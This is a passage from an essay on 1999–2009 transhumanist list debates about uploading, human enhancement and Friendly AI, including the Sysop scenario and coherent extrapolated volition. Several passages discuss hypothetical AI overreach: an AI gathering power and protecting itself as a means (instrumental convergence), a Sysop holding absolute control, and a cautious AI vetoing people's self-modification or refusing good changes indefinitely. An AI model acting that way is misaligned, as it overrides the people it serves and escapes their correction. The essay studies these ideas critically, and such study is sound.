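People could also build neither, and den Otter was right to refuse a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had a better chance without AI. He observed that there had been no nuclear war in the fifty years since the bomb was invented, and that most people would probably survive one. Yudkowsky answered that nuclear arsenals had taken years to build and that two powers held each other in check, whereas one person in a laboratory might use nanotechnology to make a complete arsenal within hours. He thought such a war was close to inevitable given enough time. If he was right, gambling on AI was reasonable even at poor odds.

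Yudkowsky roughly estimated the chance of benevolence at 50 per cent, saying that his estimate was 10 per cent on some days and 70 per cent on others.

Den Otter offered estimates of his own. He put the chances of survival under mass uploading at better than 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for those taking part, depending on how fast AI and nanotechnology developed. He reasoned that uploaded people would either keep the main parts of their personalities or lose them. If they kept them, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest probably wouldn't risk a deadly fight over it. If they lost them, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. Suppose uploads keep their personalities with probability *k*, and humanity's chance of survival in that case is *a*. Using Yudkowsky's 10 per cent for the other case, humanity's overall chance is

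*ka* + (1 − *k*) × 0.10,

which is more than 10 per cent whenever *a* is.

Yudkowsky thought the loss of personality was much more likely, which brings the total back towards 10 per cent. He also objected that the formula applies only if the world lasts long enough for anyone to upload. Waiting would be far worse for some people than for others. If den Otter had not already allowed for the risk of disaster during the wait, a participant with a 50 per cent chance could accept an 80 per cent risk and still do as well as with the pessimistic AI, since 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. For everyone else, whose chance might be only slightly above 10 per cent, almost any extra risk would make waiting the worse choice. Den Otter said he wasn't excluding anyone and that people excluded themselves by not caring, but people who had never heard of uploading would share the danger too.

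Neither man's figures show how much difference a person's work could make, which is what someone choosing a project most needs to know. Den Otter pointed out that AI researchers were helping to create the odds they cited, and that enhancement could become the most likely route if some of the leading names switched to it. Yudkowsky thought the gap between the dates was too large for that to happen. He was happy for den Otter to try, as long as den Otter didn't slow anyone else down. Den Otter had remarked, with a winking face, that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI "wouldn't be all that hard". Yudkowsky replied that "you can't steer a car by selectively shooting out the tires", and that whoever shot him would also lose a researcher on intelligence enhancement.

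### Altruism as the default

Yudkowsky suspected that den Otter favoured the 1 per cent chance only because he thought he could increase it. Yudkowsky described the chance of a friendly superintelligence as "absolute". He could treat it as fixed because he did not then think its builders had to make it benevolent. He wrote that "altruism is the default state of intelligence" and that selfishness "takes *work*".

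Yudkowsky argued that an unselfish AI would be simpler than a selfish one. A reasoning system that assumes some choices are better than others can start looking for the better ones without any built-in goals. To make it selfish, a programmer has to add a special rule that one particular being matters more than the rest. Den Otter answered that a system must survive to pursue anything, so some selfishness is necessary. Yudkowsky accepted that survival is useful for most goals, but only as a means. This was a large concession, because an AI that protects itself and gathers power merely as a means could be just as dangerous as a selfish one. AI safety researchers later worried about this under the name "instrumental convergence".

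Yudkowsky used "altruism" to mean doing what is right, whatever that turned out to be, rather than kindness to people. He thought a superintelligence might discover that doing right did not require human beings. He could therefore believe in altruism by default and still give humanity only even odds. He told den Otter that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He would oppose anyone who tried to program the first AIs either to exterminate people or to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against harming humans. At this stage he wanted to build an AI that would decide whether humans should exist, rather than tell people to wait for an AI that would advise them on improving themselves.

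Den Otter noted on 5 August that Yudkowsky had changed his views radically before, was still young, and might do so again. Yudkowsky's views did change again. *Creating Friendly AI*, published two years later, treated benevolence as dependent on an AI's design and set out the features he thought it required. In a December 2004 post to SL4, he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs". He partly blamed years of arguing with relatives and others who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, but that defending this point had led him to be wrong about machines.

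This change undercuts Yudkowsky's case for hurrying. If good design can raise the chance of a benevolent superintelligence above 10 per cent, reaching AI sooner could be worse than reaching it later. The change does not prove den Otter's claim that rational minds are naturally selfish, but den Otter's warning about bugs in the first program was closer to Yudkowsky's later position than anything Yudkowsky had said in reply.

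### Atkins's case for going slowly

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, agreed with den Otter that people should be enhanced before AI was built, but did not want a race to be first. In September 2000 Atkins proposed that people voluntarily add computing power to themselves, starting with portable devices and moving on to implants. She thought people enhanced this way were more likely than an AI to remain friendly to humanity. She also suspected that people were not bright or cooperative enough to build a full AI and would have to become smarter first.

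Eugene Leitl thought this could work in principle but would be too slow. Brain surgery is dangerous, and joining neurons to digital hardware requires a deep understanding of both. He expected that in twenty or thirty years computers would be powerful enough to breed an AI by simulated evolution, while augmentation would have made "scarcely any headway". The AI would then improve itself so quickly that it would leave enhanced people behind along with everyone else. He also doubted that enhanced people's human origins would matter in the long run, because competition would push uploads and AIs towards the same form.

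Atkins replied that augmentation was already happening gradually, and that many people expected office workers to be online more or less continuously by 2009. That was a fair forecast of the smartphone. But a phone needs no surgery and can be put down, so its success is weak evidence that people will accept implants.

Atkins made the case more fully in May 2001, after Yudkowsky had written that a significant faction regarded a slow Singularity as silly. She answered that the fast route relied on "a lot of 'friggin magic'", because people would have to build a superintelligence that was also wise and Friendly. She agreed that this would be fabulous, but said that many people found it hard to believe, that a miscalculation would be "completely catastrophic", and that even success would make life as everyone knew it irrelevant overnight. Gradual augmentation, she argued, might be the only way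 for humans to become more than human without mass destruction and terror, and the best way to keep what evolution had done well, such as compassion.

Atkins expected the slow route to bring a lot of suffering, and possibly a catastrophe. She valued it because people would grow into something new themselves, instead of having a few programmers or a single ruling superintelligence such as the Sysop impose the change. Her argument has an advantage over den Otter's because it doesn't need everyone to stay at the same level. If many people improve by small amounts, others can see what goes wrong and stop copying it. But she had no answer to Leitl's problem of an AI arriving first, except to doubt that unenhanced people could build one.

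### What enhancement would cost

Yudkowsky's ideas for enhancement had changed since his 1996 plan, which involved putting implants in children. In November 2001 the philosopher Mark Walker urged transhumanists to take genetic engineering more seriously, since people could start on it "right after lunch". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Intelligence enhancement*, disagreed. He wrote that people don't know how to make a person smarter just because they can edit DNA, any more than they know how to make an AI because they can write ones and zeroes. A programmer can test a change at once, while a genetic engineer would have to wait fourteen years for the child to grow up, and would be breaking the law.

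Yudkowsky suggested instead implanting matching grids of electrodes in two adults' brains and linking them so that activity in one brain could drive activity in the other. The two brains might then learn to read each other's signals and "start talking to each other". If a pair was not intelligent enough, the experimenters could link more people, perhaps 64 or more. Yudkowsky called this his best guess and admitted that it depended on an unproven theory of how the brain represents information. He thought the experiment would be illegal, but not immoral if the subjects were adults.

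On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organizations working on human intelligence enhancement, and would give them every idea he had. They would need "at least a hundred million dollars per year to get started" and a way around their legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices. He saw no sign of either. He wrote that he worked at an institute "for Artificial Intelligence" because humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, while computers kept getting faster.

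In this statement, Yudkowsky was choosing the project that a small nonprofit could afford, against a deadline set by the falling price of computing. He didn't argue that enhanced people would be more dangerous than an AI or that they would go mad. A rich enough donor could have overturned his reason, but not his objections to uploading. The statement survives in a reader's comment on his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), which describes his realization in late 2002 that he was not ready to build an AI. The reader asked whether finding Friendly AI harder and more dangerous than he had thought had led him to reconsider human enhancement, and could not tell whether he had written about the hundred million dollars before or after the 2002 realization.

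## 2001–2004: Should an AI have to approve changes to a human mind

Waiting for superhuman help began as a rule Yudkowsky set for himself. In March 1999, four months before he and den Otter argued about uploading, he joked with another Extropian, Lee Daniel Crocker, about who belonged on a list of sane people and who on a "No-Upload list" of dangerous ones. Yudkowsky put himself and Crocker on the sane list because, he explained, neither of them "would dream of doing anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence" to reach the truth regardless of the ideas they started with.

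This modest rule covered only irrevocable acts, so people could still try a drug that wears off. It did not mention an AI, since the superintelligence might be their own. It depended on all sufficiently intelligent minds reaching the same conclusions, in which case it hardly matters whose intelligence people use. In the same post Yudkowsky allowed that Powers might be sensitive to where they started, but he worried more about "some first-stage transhuman running amuck", and named den Otter as one of the people who concerned him. Someone with that worry has a reason to want the rule enforced on others. Once Yudkowsky stopped believing that intelligence alone brings benevolence, "enough superintelligence" was not sufficient, and the help had to come from a mind with the right goals.

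### The Sysop Scenario

In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an enforcer called the Sysop, an operating system for the solar system. He arrived at it by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software inside "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. Yudkowsky thought Egan had not explained why the polises are at peace.

Suppose every AI that reached superintelligence founded its own polis and ran it by its own definition of Friendliness. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressor will eventually appear and consume everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears. For illustration, if each new superintelligence has an independent 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of having none among a hundred is 0.99^100, or about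 37 per cent. Among five hundred, it is under 1 per cent. If defence is easier than attack, the result could be even worse, because the rulers of a "hell polis" could create and torture trillions of minds and nobody outside could break in to stop them. A single operating system underlying all the communities would prevent both outcomes.

The AI would develop nanotechnology and then let every living person choose whether to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

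Yudkowsky often summarised Friendliness as, in part, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" seems to leave people free to make themselves stupid on purpose, but the Sysop would still restrict some self-experiments. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who created a new citizen should have to give it enough computing power to live on, since otherwise people could copy themselves into poverty within seconds. He also wrote that the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create another sentient being and abuse it. That rule would presumably forbid Den Otter's plan to test changes on copies of himself and then delete them. Because the rule protects only other people, he would still have been free to make the same changes directly to himself, untested. This could leave people with only the riskier method, unless the Sysop can predict the outcome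 without creating a conscious copy.

### Leitl's objection to absolute enforcement

Eugene Leitl, who had doubted in 2000 that augmentation could keep up with AI, attacked the Sysop on the Extropians list in June 2002. He objected mainly to its control rather than its rules, writing that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil" whatever the nature of the ruler. He also expected permanent enforcement of a fixed consensus to lead to stagnation.

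Yudkowsky answered on 9 June by asking whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between making a crime physically impossible and deterring it with threats, except that threats cause more fear and pain. Modern societies outlaw slavery and enforce the ban imperfectly, and he could not see what evil perfect enforcement would add. As for stagnation, he said the AI would learn how people come to improve their moral views and would not lock in its programmers' views.

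The comparison with physics does not answer the objection. Gravity does not reflect anyone's opinion about how people should live, and it cannot wrong anyone. A Sysop's rules would come from a mind that could have chosen others, and people living under such a mind would depend on its goodwill even if it never interfered with them. The slavery example also supports Leitl's position, because American law once required citizens to help return escaped slaves, and many people did good by breaking it. Perfect enforcement is an improvement only when the rule is right. Nobody could disobey a Sysop, so disobedience could never show that one of its rules was mistaken.

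Leitl distinguished a "hard" block, which physically stops an act, from a "soft" one, in which the AI predicts what someone will do and adjusts their planning so that they never try. He thought the difference didn't matter for his argument, but Yudkowsky thought it mattered enormously. The hard block seemed fine to Yudkowsky, but he called the soft one "entirely evil".

The distinction between blocking an act and altering a mind is clear when the act is firing a gun, but less clear when the act is modifying one's own mind. Suppose an uploaded woman wants to delete her ambition and the Sysop refuses. The Sysop has altered nothing in her, but she keeps an ambition she tried to delete because a more powerful mind decided that she should. This is still better than the Sysop rewriting her so that she no longer wants the deletion, but it gives the Sysop a say over what she is as well as what she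 does.

Yudkowsky also replied that society and physics already left him fewer choices than he would have in a Friendly AI's world. This is plausible, since nobody in 2002 could upload their mind, and an AI that refused one request in ten would still grant nine that had been impossible. But Leitl could instead compare the Sysop's world with a future in which people had the same technology and no Sysop.

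Yudkowsky also said that if Leitl's argument was good, a Friendly AI would recognise that. This reply relies on the AI to judge whether it should hold power, so a flaw in its values could corrupt its answer. He added that he had already stopped talking about the Sysop Scenario because people kept confusing it with the principles of Friendly AI.

### What a wiser version of someone would choose

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2004) made a proposal that left the rules open. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him get the diamond.

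Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would ask the same question about all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky explains that, in principle, the AI is approximating what would happen if someone upgraded each person's mind, inserted new knowledge, had them think for a year, and looked at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. CEV therefore uses imagined self-modification to decide what to do for people who have not modified themselves. Yudkowsky hoped the AI could do this without creating conscious simulations, but worried that avoiding them might bias the results.

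He gives three measures of how far to trust such an estimate. Suppose Fred asks to have his capacity for grief removed, and the AI predicts that a wiser Fred would object.

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the objection to the present Fred. It is short if he would agree as soon as he heard the reason, medium if he would need years of education, and long if he would find the objection incomprehensible.
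- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wiser Fred is. If half of Fred's plausible futures object and the other half approve, the spread is large.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would complain about losing his grief and complain equally about keeping it.

Yudkowsky wanted great distance or spread to weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not urge anyone to eat cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying it. People's future selves should find it easy to block a choice they would predictably regret, but the AI should demand much better evidence before acting on their positive recommendations.

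This is the closest the paper comes to an AI veto over self-modification. Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on distance and influence. He decided that they were his guesses about a pleasant world humanity might choose, and that they did not necessarily belong in the AI's starting program. He does write that one should never act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto", but he is addressing the programmers of a Friendly AI, not people who want to alter their brains.

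Yudkowsky suspected that if self-modification were a routine part of life, people would treat regret after a change much like Fred's regret at opening the wrong box. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to stop hating anyone. If the AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, it should not count the murder as something Fred really wants.

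Here the changed Fred corrects the unchanged one, which seems right because Fred wanted to change in that direction. But regret is a poor guide to changes that remove the capacity for it, as wireheading does while the current is on. To recognize wireheading as a mistake, the AI has to consult a Fred who fully understands the operation and has not had it.

CEV would not make a good adviser, either. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". He also preferred a small set of background rules, which everyone could learn, to an AI that managed each person's life. Someone planning to remove their grief might therefore find it impossible, just as living to 300 is impossible now, and get no explanation.

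Samantha Atkins, who had argued for gradual augmentation in 2001, asked why humanity should not simply improve itself. Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up", and that it need not last forever. The SL4 member Metaqualia (2004) posted a chat that May in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*. In it, Yudkowsky said the AI should stop extrapolating where prediction became too chaotic and "just wait for the humans to grow up". Metaqualia, paraphrasing him, joked that they would then "blow themselves up on their own". The difficulty is real, because an AI that steps back wherever it is uncertain will step back from some of the most dangerous changes.

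### Wilson and Hagen

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* gave SL4 a concrete case to argue about. He announced on the list in 2004 that he had finished it, having left it half-written since 2001. Bostrom feared that once minds can copy and edit themselves, those that spend time on humour, love, art and friendship might lose out to minds that only work. He called the minds that make time for such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. One remedy he considered was a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could restrain such competition.

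Sebastian Hagen, another subscriber, liked the idea of minds that only work. He wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. His goal was "whatever has objective moral relevance". He didn't know what that was, so for the time being he wanted more intelligence working on the question.

In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (1 October 2004), Michael Wilson told Hagen that "you shouldn't even be considering self-modification" without a clue about the basic issues, and that intuition was worse than useless for understanding them. He said Hagen's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" plan could mean two things. Hagen might stop wanting leisure, which would change his goals, or he might remove subjective experience altogether, which would change how he reasoned and leave nobody there to have an experience. Hagen had not said which he meant,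 and admitted to having no clear ideas about consciousness.

Wilson took the possibility seriously because he expected a mind without experience to reach its goals more efficiently. He regarded "qualia", the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, as products of irrational design and poor introspection. Jeff Medina had objected that removing them would gain nothing of value, since blind people are not more competitive than sighted ones. Medina argued that if pain disrupts someone's thinking, the fault lies in the link between the pain and the disruption, and one can change that link without removing the pain. Wilson replied that such links are a large part of what a feeling is, and that the effects of changing them might spread unpredictably in a brain as tangled as the human one. He saw this as a reason "to be absolutely sure what you're doing before you start self-improving".

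No one could meet that standard if it were taken literally. No surgeon is absolutely sure of an operation, and people would probably have to become more intelligent before they could be sure about changing their own intelligence. The standard is more reasonable as a warning specifically against removing experience. Wilson pointed out that empathy depends on linking one's own feelings to other people's. A mind without feelings could still calculate how others would react, but it would have lost the basis of most human morality. He also took comfort in thinking that people could improve enormously without giving up experience, even if they never became as efficient as a mind that had none.

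Wilson wanted more than caution from Hagen. He feared that if people were free to become efficient minds with no inner life, "selfish replicators" would fill the universe. He therefore saw CEV, which he called CV, as a reason to ensure that nobody could take this step, in the AI's simulation or in reality, unless everyone who might be affected understood and approved of letting such minds claim resources. This left the decision to people, not to an AI. In practice, his condition amounts to a ban unless the new minds live apart from everyone else, because if only one person in a million objected, a world of six billion would contain 6,000 objectors. Wilson did consider isolating minds that lacked experience from those that had it.

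Requiring people to understand what they approve gives the AI a role again. Wilson observed that people need something more intelligent than themselves to inform them fully about questions too complex for them. If they can't follow even the explanation, it has to apply their preferences and form an opinion on their behalf. CEV was supposed to create this adviser by extrapolating the person being advised.

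Wilson saw a gap in this plan that Yudkowsky's paper does not directly address. The extrapolation might destroy something you would consider important if you knew about it. You can't warn the AI because you don't recognise that this thing is at risk, and your extrapolated self doesn't report the loss. Suppose a person's sense of humour disappears during their fifty imagined years of growth. They never thought to list it among the things they valued, and their future self doesn't miss it.

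Wilson concluded that the AI running the process would have to act as a "neutral party" and look for such breaks itself. That would help, because the loss is by definition one the person would care about if told. The AI need not decide whether humour matters if it can notice that the humour has gone and ask. But many things change in fifty years, including prejudices and fears that are no loss, and the AI would have to choose which changes to mention. To do that, it would need some idea of what is valuable, which is what the extrapolation was meant to discover. Wilson also noted that an AI that talks to simulated people may reveal to them that they are in a simulation, which could change what they decide.

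Hagen asked what right anyone had to call a society without experience worthless when they understood neither that society nor objective morality. Wilson answered that possible futures compete, so people have to choose which to aim for, and that humanity's present will should count. He also asked what the hurry was, since if something prevented the efficient minds from taking over, being less efficient would only make things take longer.

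Yudkowsky's paper offers Hagen some support here. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thought interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He argued that something in a good future is bound to horrify people in the present, so letting them inspect that future and reject it is no trivial matter. The same is true when one person looks at a wiser version of themselves. Hagen's case is unusual, though, because an American of 1800 who visited 2000 would at least find people there, enjoying or suffering what they had become.

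### Advice, harm to others and harm to oneself

An AI could make two kinds of mistake about a proposed change. It could let through something harmful or stop something good.

An AI that only gives advice cannot stop anyone, so it typically fails because people ignore it. Yudkowsky thought it unacceptable for a genie to explain why a wish is dangerous and then grant it anyway, and he saw little moral difference "between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". He held humans to a different standard. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought people should accept the friend's decision, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. His genie argument has force when the AI performs the change itself, but it is weaker when the AI declines to help and the person goes elsewhere. Advice might also restrict people more than it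 appears to, because an adviser that can predict how someone will respond to every possible wording can steer the decision through its choice of words.

Barring changes that harm others is easier to defend, and the Sysop's rules were mostly of this kind. But such a rule would allow almost any disaster that harmed only the person making the change. In Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, someone having a bad day edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so they make another small edit, and continue until they are never unhappy. They harm nobody else, and they choose each step freely. Even an AI trying to prevent self-harm would miss this if it judged each edit separately. Wilson had asked the more useful question of whether there was a likely path of small improvements from him to a "paperclip optimiser", a mind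 that cares only about making paperclips.

The bar could also forbid too much, because "harm" can be defined broadly. Wilson thought Hagen's plan harmed others by creating a competitor they could not match. By that standard, a woman who no longer needs sleep harms every colleague who does. A Sysop could allow competition but prevent theft by guaranteeing everyone's share of resources. Hagen could then use his own six-billionth as efficiently as he liked. Wilson thought meaningful competition would continue even under a Sysop, but he did not say what people with guaranteed shares could lose by it.

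Barring changes that harm the person who wants them is the full AI veto, and the balance of errors can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is not. Permitting the change has an expected cost of *pH*, and forbidding it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so forbidding is better when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times as great as the benefit, the AI should refuse any change with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If the AI can instead postpone the change, and waiting loses only a tenth of the benefit and reveals whether the change is harmful, then delay is better than permission whenever the chance of harm is above 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent. A risk too small to justify a permanent ban can therefore justify a delay. This favours Wilson's "what's the hurry?", except for people such as someone who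 is dying and wants to upload, who would lose the whole benefit by waiting.

The formula also does not account for the fact that people can see when the AI permits a change that turns out badly, but not when it forbids one that would have gone well. A cautious AI could therefore refuse good changes indefinitely without meeting any evidence against its policy. It might do better to let a few volunteers try a doubtful change that can be undone, as medical researchers do.

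The self-ownership objection is that the AI has no right to fill in *H* and *B* for someone else. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as believing that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements to apply to themselves. There are strong reasons for this view. The person lives with most of the consequences and usually knows better than anyone what they care about. Doctors accept that a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment, even when refusing is plainly unwise. An AI that overruled people for their own good would be keeping them in a form that it preferred, and if it controlled all the relevant technology, they would have no alternative. But a right to be left alone does not oblige a doctor, or an AI, to perform whatever operation someone asks for. Self-ownership is therefore a stronger argument against an AI that prevents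 people from changing themselves than against one that declines to do it for them.

Christian Rovner objected that CEV is collective, so a majority's extrapolated wishes could override one person's. Such coercion didn't sound right to Rovner, who wanted people's rights to give them power over themselves but not over anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that a collective system can later vote to give each individual control, whereas a system that starts with individual control can never revise its own basic rules. He worried in particular that an AI that faithfully extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes might turn the baby into a "super-infant", since its mind contains no plan to become an adult. He speculated that humanity might require every young mind to reach something like adulthood before choosing where to go next. He left open whether an adult could then choose to return to the mind of a six-year-old.

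The example of the infant is a good reason not to leave everything to individual wishes, but it does little to justify overruling competent adults. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allowed coercion. He defended the design by saying that he wasn't sure, and that starting collectively kept the question open. But the question stays open only if the majority is willing to give up its new power to decide what others may do with their minds. His remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took over and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

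The argument from self-ownership is weakest in the case Wilson feared. People should be free to make even foolish changes to themselves, largely because they normally live with the results. If Hagen removed his capacity for experience, no one would be left to live with the result, and a mind that felt nothing would inherit his share of the solar system.

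## 2006–2009: How an enhanced mind could go wrong

Wilson and Hagen argued about a change that does exactly what the person intended. In the later 2000s Yudkowsky wrote more about changes that go wrong and leave someone cleverer but insane, or cleverer with different goals. He made his fullest comparison with AI in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published in 2008. He had circulated a draft in June 2006.

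Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, considers an extreme version of the plan to enhance people first, in which technicians scan individual humans into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent, all before anyone builds an AI. He asks whether this could happen before asking whether it would be good, because he thinks people should avoid getting attached to an option they may not have.

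### Why uploading might need more technology than AI

Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. Simulating a brain takes much more computing power than the brain itself has, because the simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information. The most likely way to scan a brain in enough detail was molecular nanotechnology, which probably could also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. For years before that, researchers would have had very detailed pictures of working neural circuits and would have tried hard to understand them. Upgrading a scanned mind would also require knowing what its parts do. By the time anyone could scan, simulate and upgrade a mind, someone would have had more than enough computing power, and probably enough knowledge, to build an AI.

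The point about computing power is solid if the simulation has to be that faithful. The point about nanotechnology is weaker, because Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that ordinary progress in microscopy might be enough, a suggestion from Ralph Merkle, whose estimate he and den Otter had argued over in 1999. The point about knowledge applies to upgrading a mind but not, as Robin Hanson had argued in 1994, to copying one. A copy could run faster, and Hanson said in 2009 that speeding up every part of a brain in the same proportion should obviously work, since evolution had no faster components to try. Another reader answered that the brain has no single clock and learns by linking events that happen within a certain interval, so a mind running at a different speed from the world around it might learn badly. That seems a smaller problem for an upload in a simulated world that runs at the same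 speed as the upload.

Yudkowsky compared building an AI to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, and enhancing a human to enlarging a bird. In the full comparison, which also appeared in Korean in *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, the bird's engineers face a nearly impossible task. They must start with an existing bird and alter the design in small steps, each of which has to work, until the bird is as big as a 747 and flies as fast as one. Then they must make all these changes to a living bird without killing or hurting it.

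The aeroplane is easier, but the analogy is convincing only because the target is so large. Someone who just wants a faster pigeon should start with a pigeon, as breeders of racing pigeons do.

Yudkowsky also used the comparison to argue that nobody could build the machine without first understanding intelligence. That argument has held up poorly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, written when the biggest neural networks were about a thousandth of the size of a human brain, argues that size and training time matter more than the brain's secrets. Developers have since made great progress by making networks bigger and training them longer, while still understanding little of how they think. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before uploading, but partly for the wrong reason.

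### How powerful an enhancement has to be

Yudkowsky thought there were ways to enhance people besides uploading. With part of the same technology, researchers could add neurons to a living brain, or connect brains to computers or to each other. But he thought any method meant to help humanity survive had to produce a sane and kind mind that was literally smarter than any human. He wrote that taking a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range is different from raising an average person to an IQ of 140. Caffeine or piracetam, a drug that some people take to improve their memory, might help a little, but neither will make anyone much smarter than Einstein. People working on an enhancement that falls short of that might do more good by finding an extremely smart person and setting them to work on the problem.

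This is a fair point about the single best mind, but enhancement could also make exceptional minds more common. On the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160. If everyone gained 15 points, about one in 740 would, which is roughly 43 times as many people, even if none was smarter than the smartest person alive before.

The high bar also creates a dilemma. Yudkowsky thought the danger of insanity grew with distance from the brain's natural design, so an enhancement strong enough to matter is also the kind most likely to drive someone mad, and a mad person who is much smarter than everyone else endangers the whole world. When he asked how much damage an evil augmented human could do, his first thought was that such a person might be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI.

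He granted that enhancement had one large advantage, because a kind human already has all the moral complexity that programmers would have to give an AI. But he thought programmers could design an AI to improve itself stably, with several layers of precautions and wide margins of safety, while natural selection had built none of these into the brain. However, he was comparing the brain people have with an AI that nobody had built. In the same chapter, he warned that the users of a neural network cannot tell how it reaches its decisions, and that the AI methods made powerful by decades of refinement might be fundamentally unsuited to Friendly AI. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so they lack much of the advantage he claimed for a carefully designed AI.

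### Why he would not wait for enhanced people

Yudkowsky refused to stop working on Friendly AI and wait for augmented humans who might do it better, because "the wait could be fatal" if enhancement took longer than AI. He feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would not approve experiments on people, and that even geniuses would need years to learn their trade. Continuing the work would do no harm even if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement.

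This argument holds only if AI is dangerous as soon as it arrives. In *Two draft papers*, posted to the Extropians' list, Hanson (2006) said he got stuck on Yudkowsky's idea that one fairly isolated AI could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on "unarticulated intuitions." In Hanson's view, knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. A person shares ideas within their own head far more easily than with other people, yet most innovation still comes from ideas that many people share. He therefore thought a lone AI would need an enormous internal advantage to outrun the rest of the world.

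Hanson was writing about AI, but his reasoning applies just as well to a lone enhanced human. If he was right, Yudkowsky overestimated both the risk of waiting and the danger from a single insane enhanced human.

Yudkowsky conceded that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human augmentation. He said he might change jobs if there were a way of augmenting people that was easier, safer and powerful enough to make a difference. He thought successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier to build, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built it first. He was arguing against people who assumed that enhancement was the safe choice. He wrote that, given the dangers, one would have to ask seriously whether Friendly AI should come before enhancement, but he left the question open.

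### Parts that depend on one another

In a January 2009 blog post he sounded less patient, and complained about people who ask why we don't just augment humans, "as if it wouldn't be a desperate race against madness".

In 1996 Yudkowsky had asked why evolution had not already made a given enhancement. Now he described what might go wrong inside the brain. Each part evolved in an environment made up of the other parts, and works properly only if they behave as they always have. Evolution has tested human brains billions of times, but only in the forms that occurred. A brain can cope with losing a neuron because every ancestor lost neurons too. No ancestor had a frontal cortex twice the normal size, so nobody should assume that the other parts could cope with one.

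Yudkowsky took his main example from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with Williams syndrome lack a stretch of chromosome 7. Most of their mental abilities are poor, but they talk fluently and are extraordinarily friendly. *Williams Syndrome and the Brain* (Lenhoff, 1997) describes a teenager with an IQ of 49 who drew an almost indecipherable elephant but spoke of its "fan ears, ears that can blow in the wind". *Everybody in the world is my friend* (2004) found that, at every age studied, young children with Williams syndrome were more sociable than children with Down syndrome and more willing to approach strangers.

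Deacon reported that the back of the cortex is unusually small in these people, while the frontal lobes are spared. He suggested that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, then have too much influence. On this account, a person's character can change without any part of the brain growing, if one part keeps its size while its neighbours shrink. The frontal cortex expanded as humans evolved from apes, and Yudkowsky used Deacon's account to argue against the idea that expanding it more would therefore take us further in the same direction.

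The friendliness and the uneven abilities are well documented, but Deacon's explanation for them is less certain. *Everybody in the world is my friend* describes a child with a smaller deletion who had many of the physical features of the syndrome but not the unusual sociability. This suggests that particular missing genes affect social behaviour, possibly without changing the balance between the lobes, though one child isn't enough to be sure. A reader, Cyan, proposed that people with Williams syndrome become good talkers because talking is the one skill they can practise, much as people without arms become dexterous with their feet. Cyan agreed that practice would not explain a child's lack of fear of strangers. Another reader said that their language is less impressive on close inspection and has characteristic grammatical errors. This evidence makes it plausible that enlarging a healthy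 frontal lobe would upset the balance, but it all comes from brains that lost something, so we can't use it to estimate by how much.

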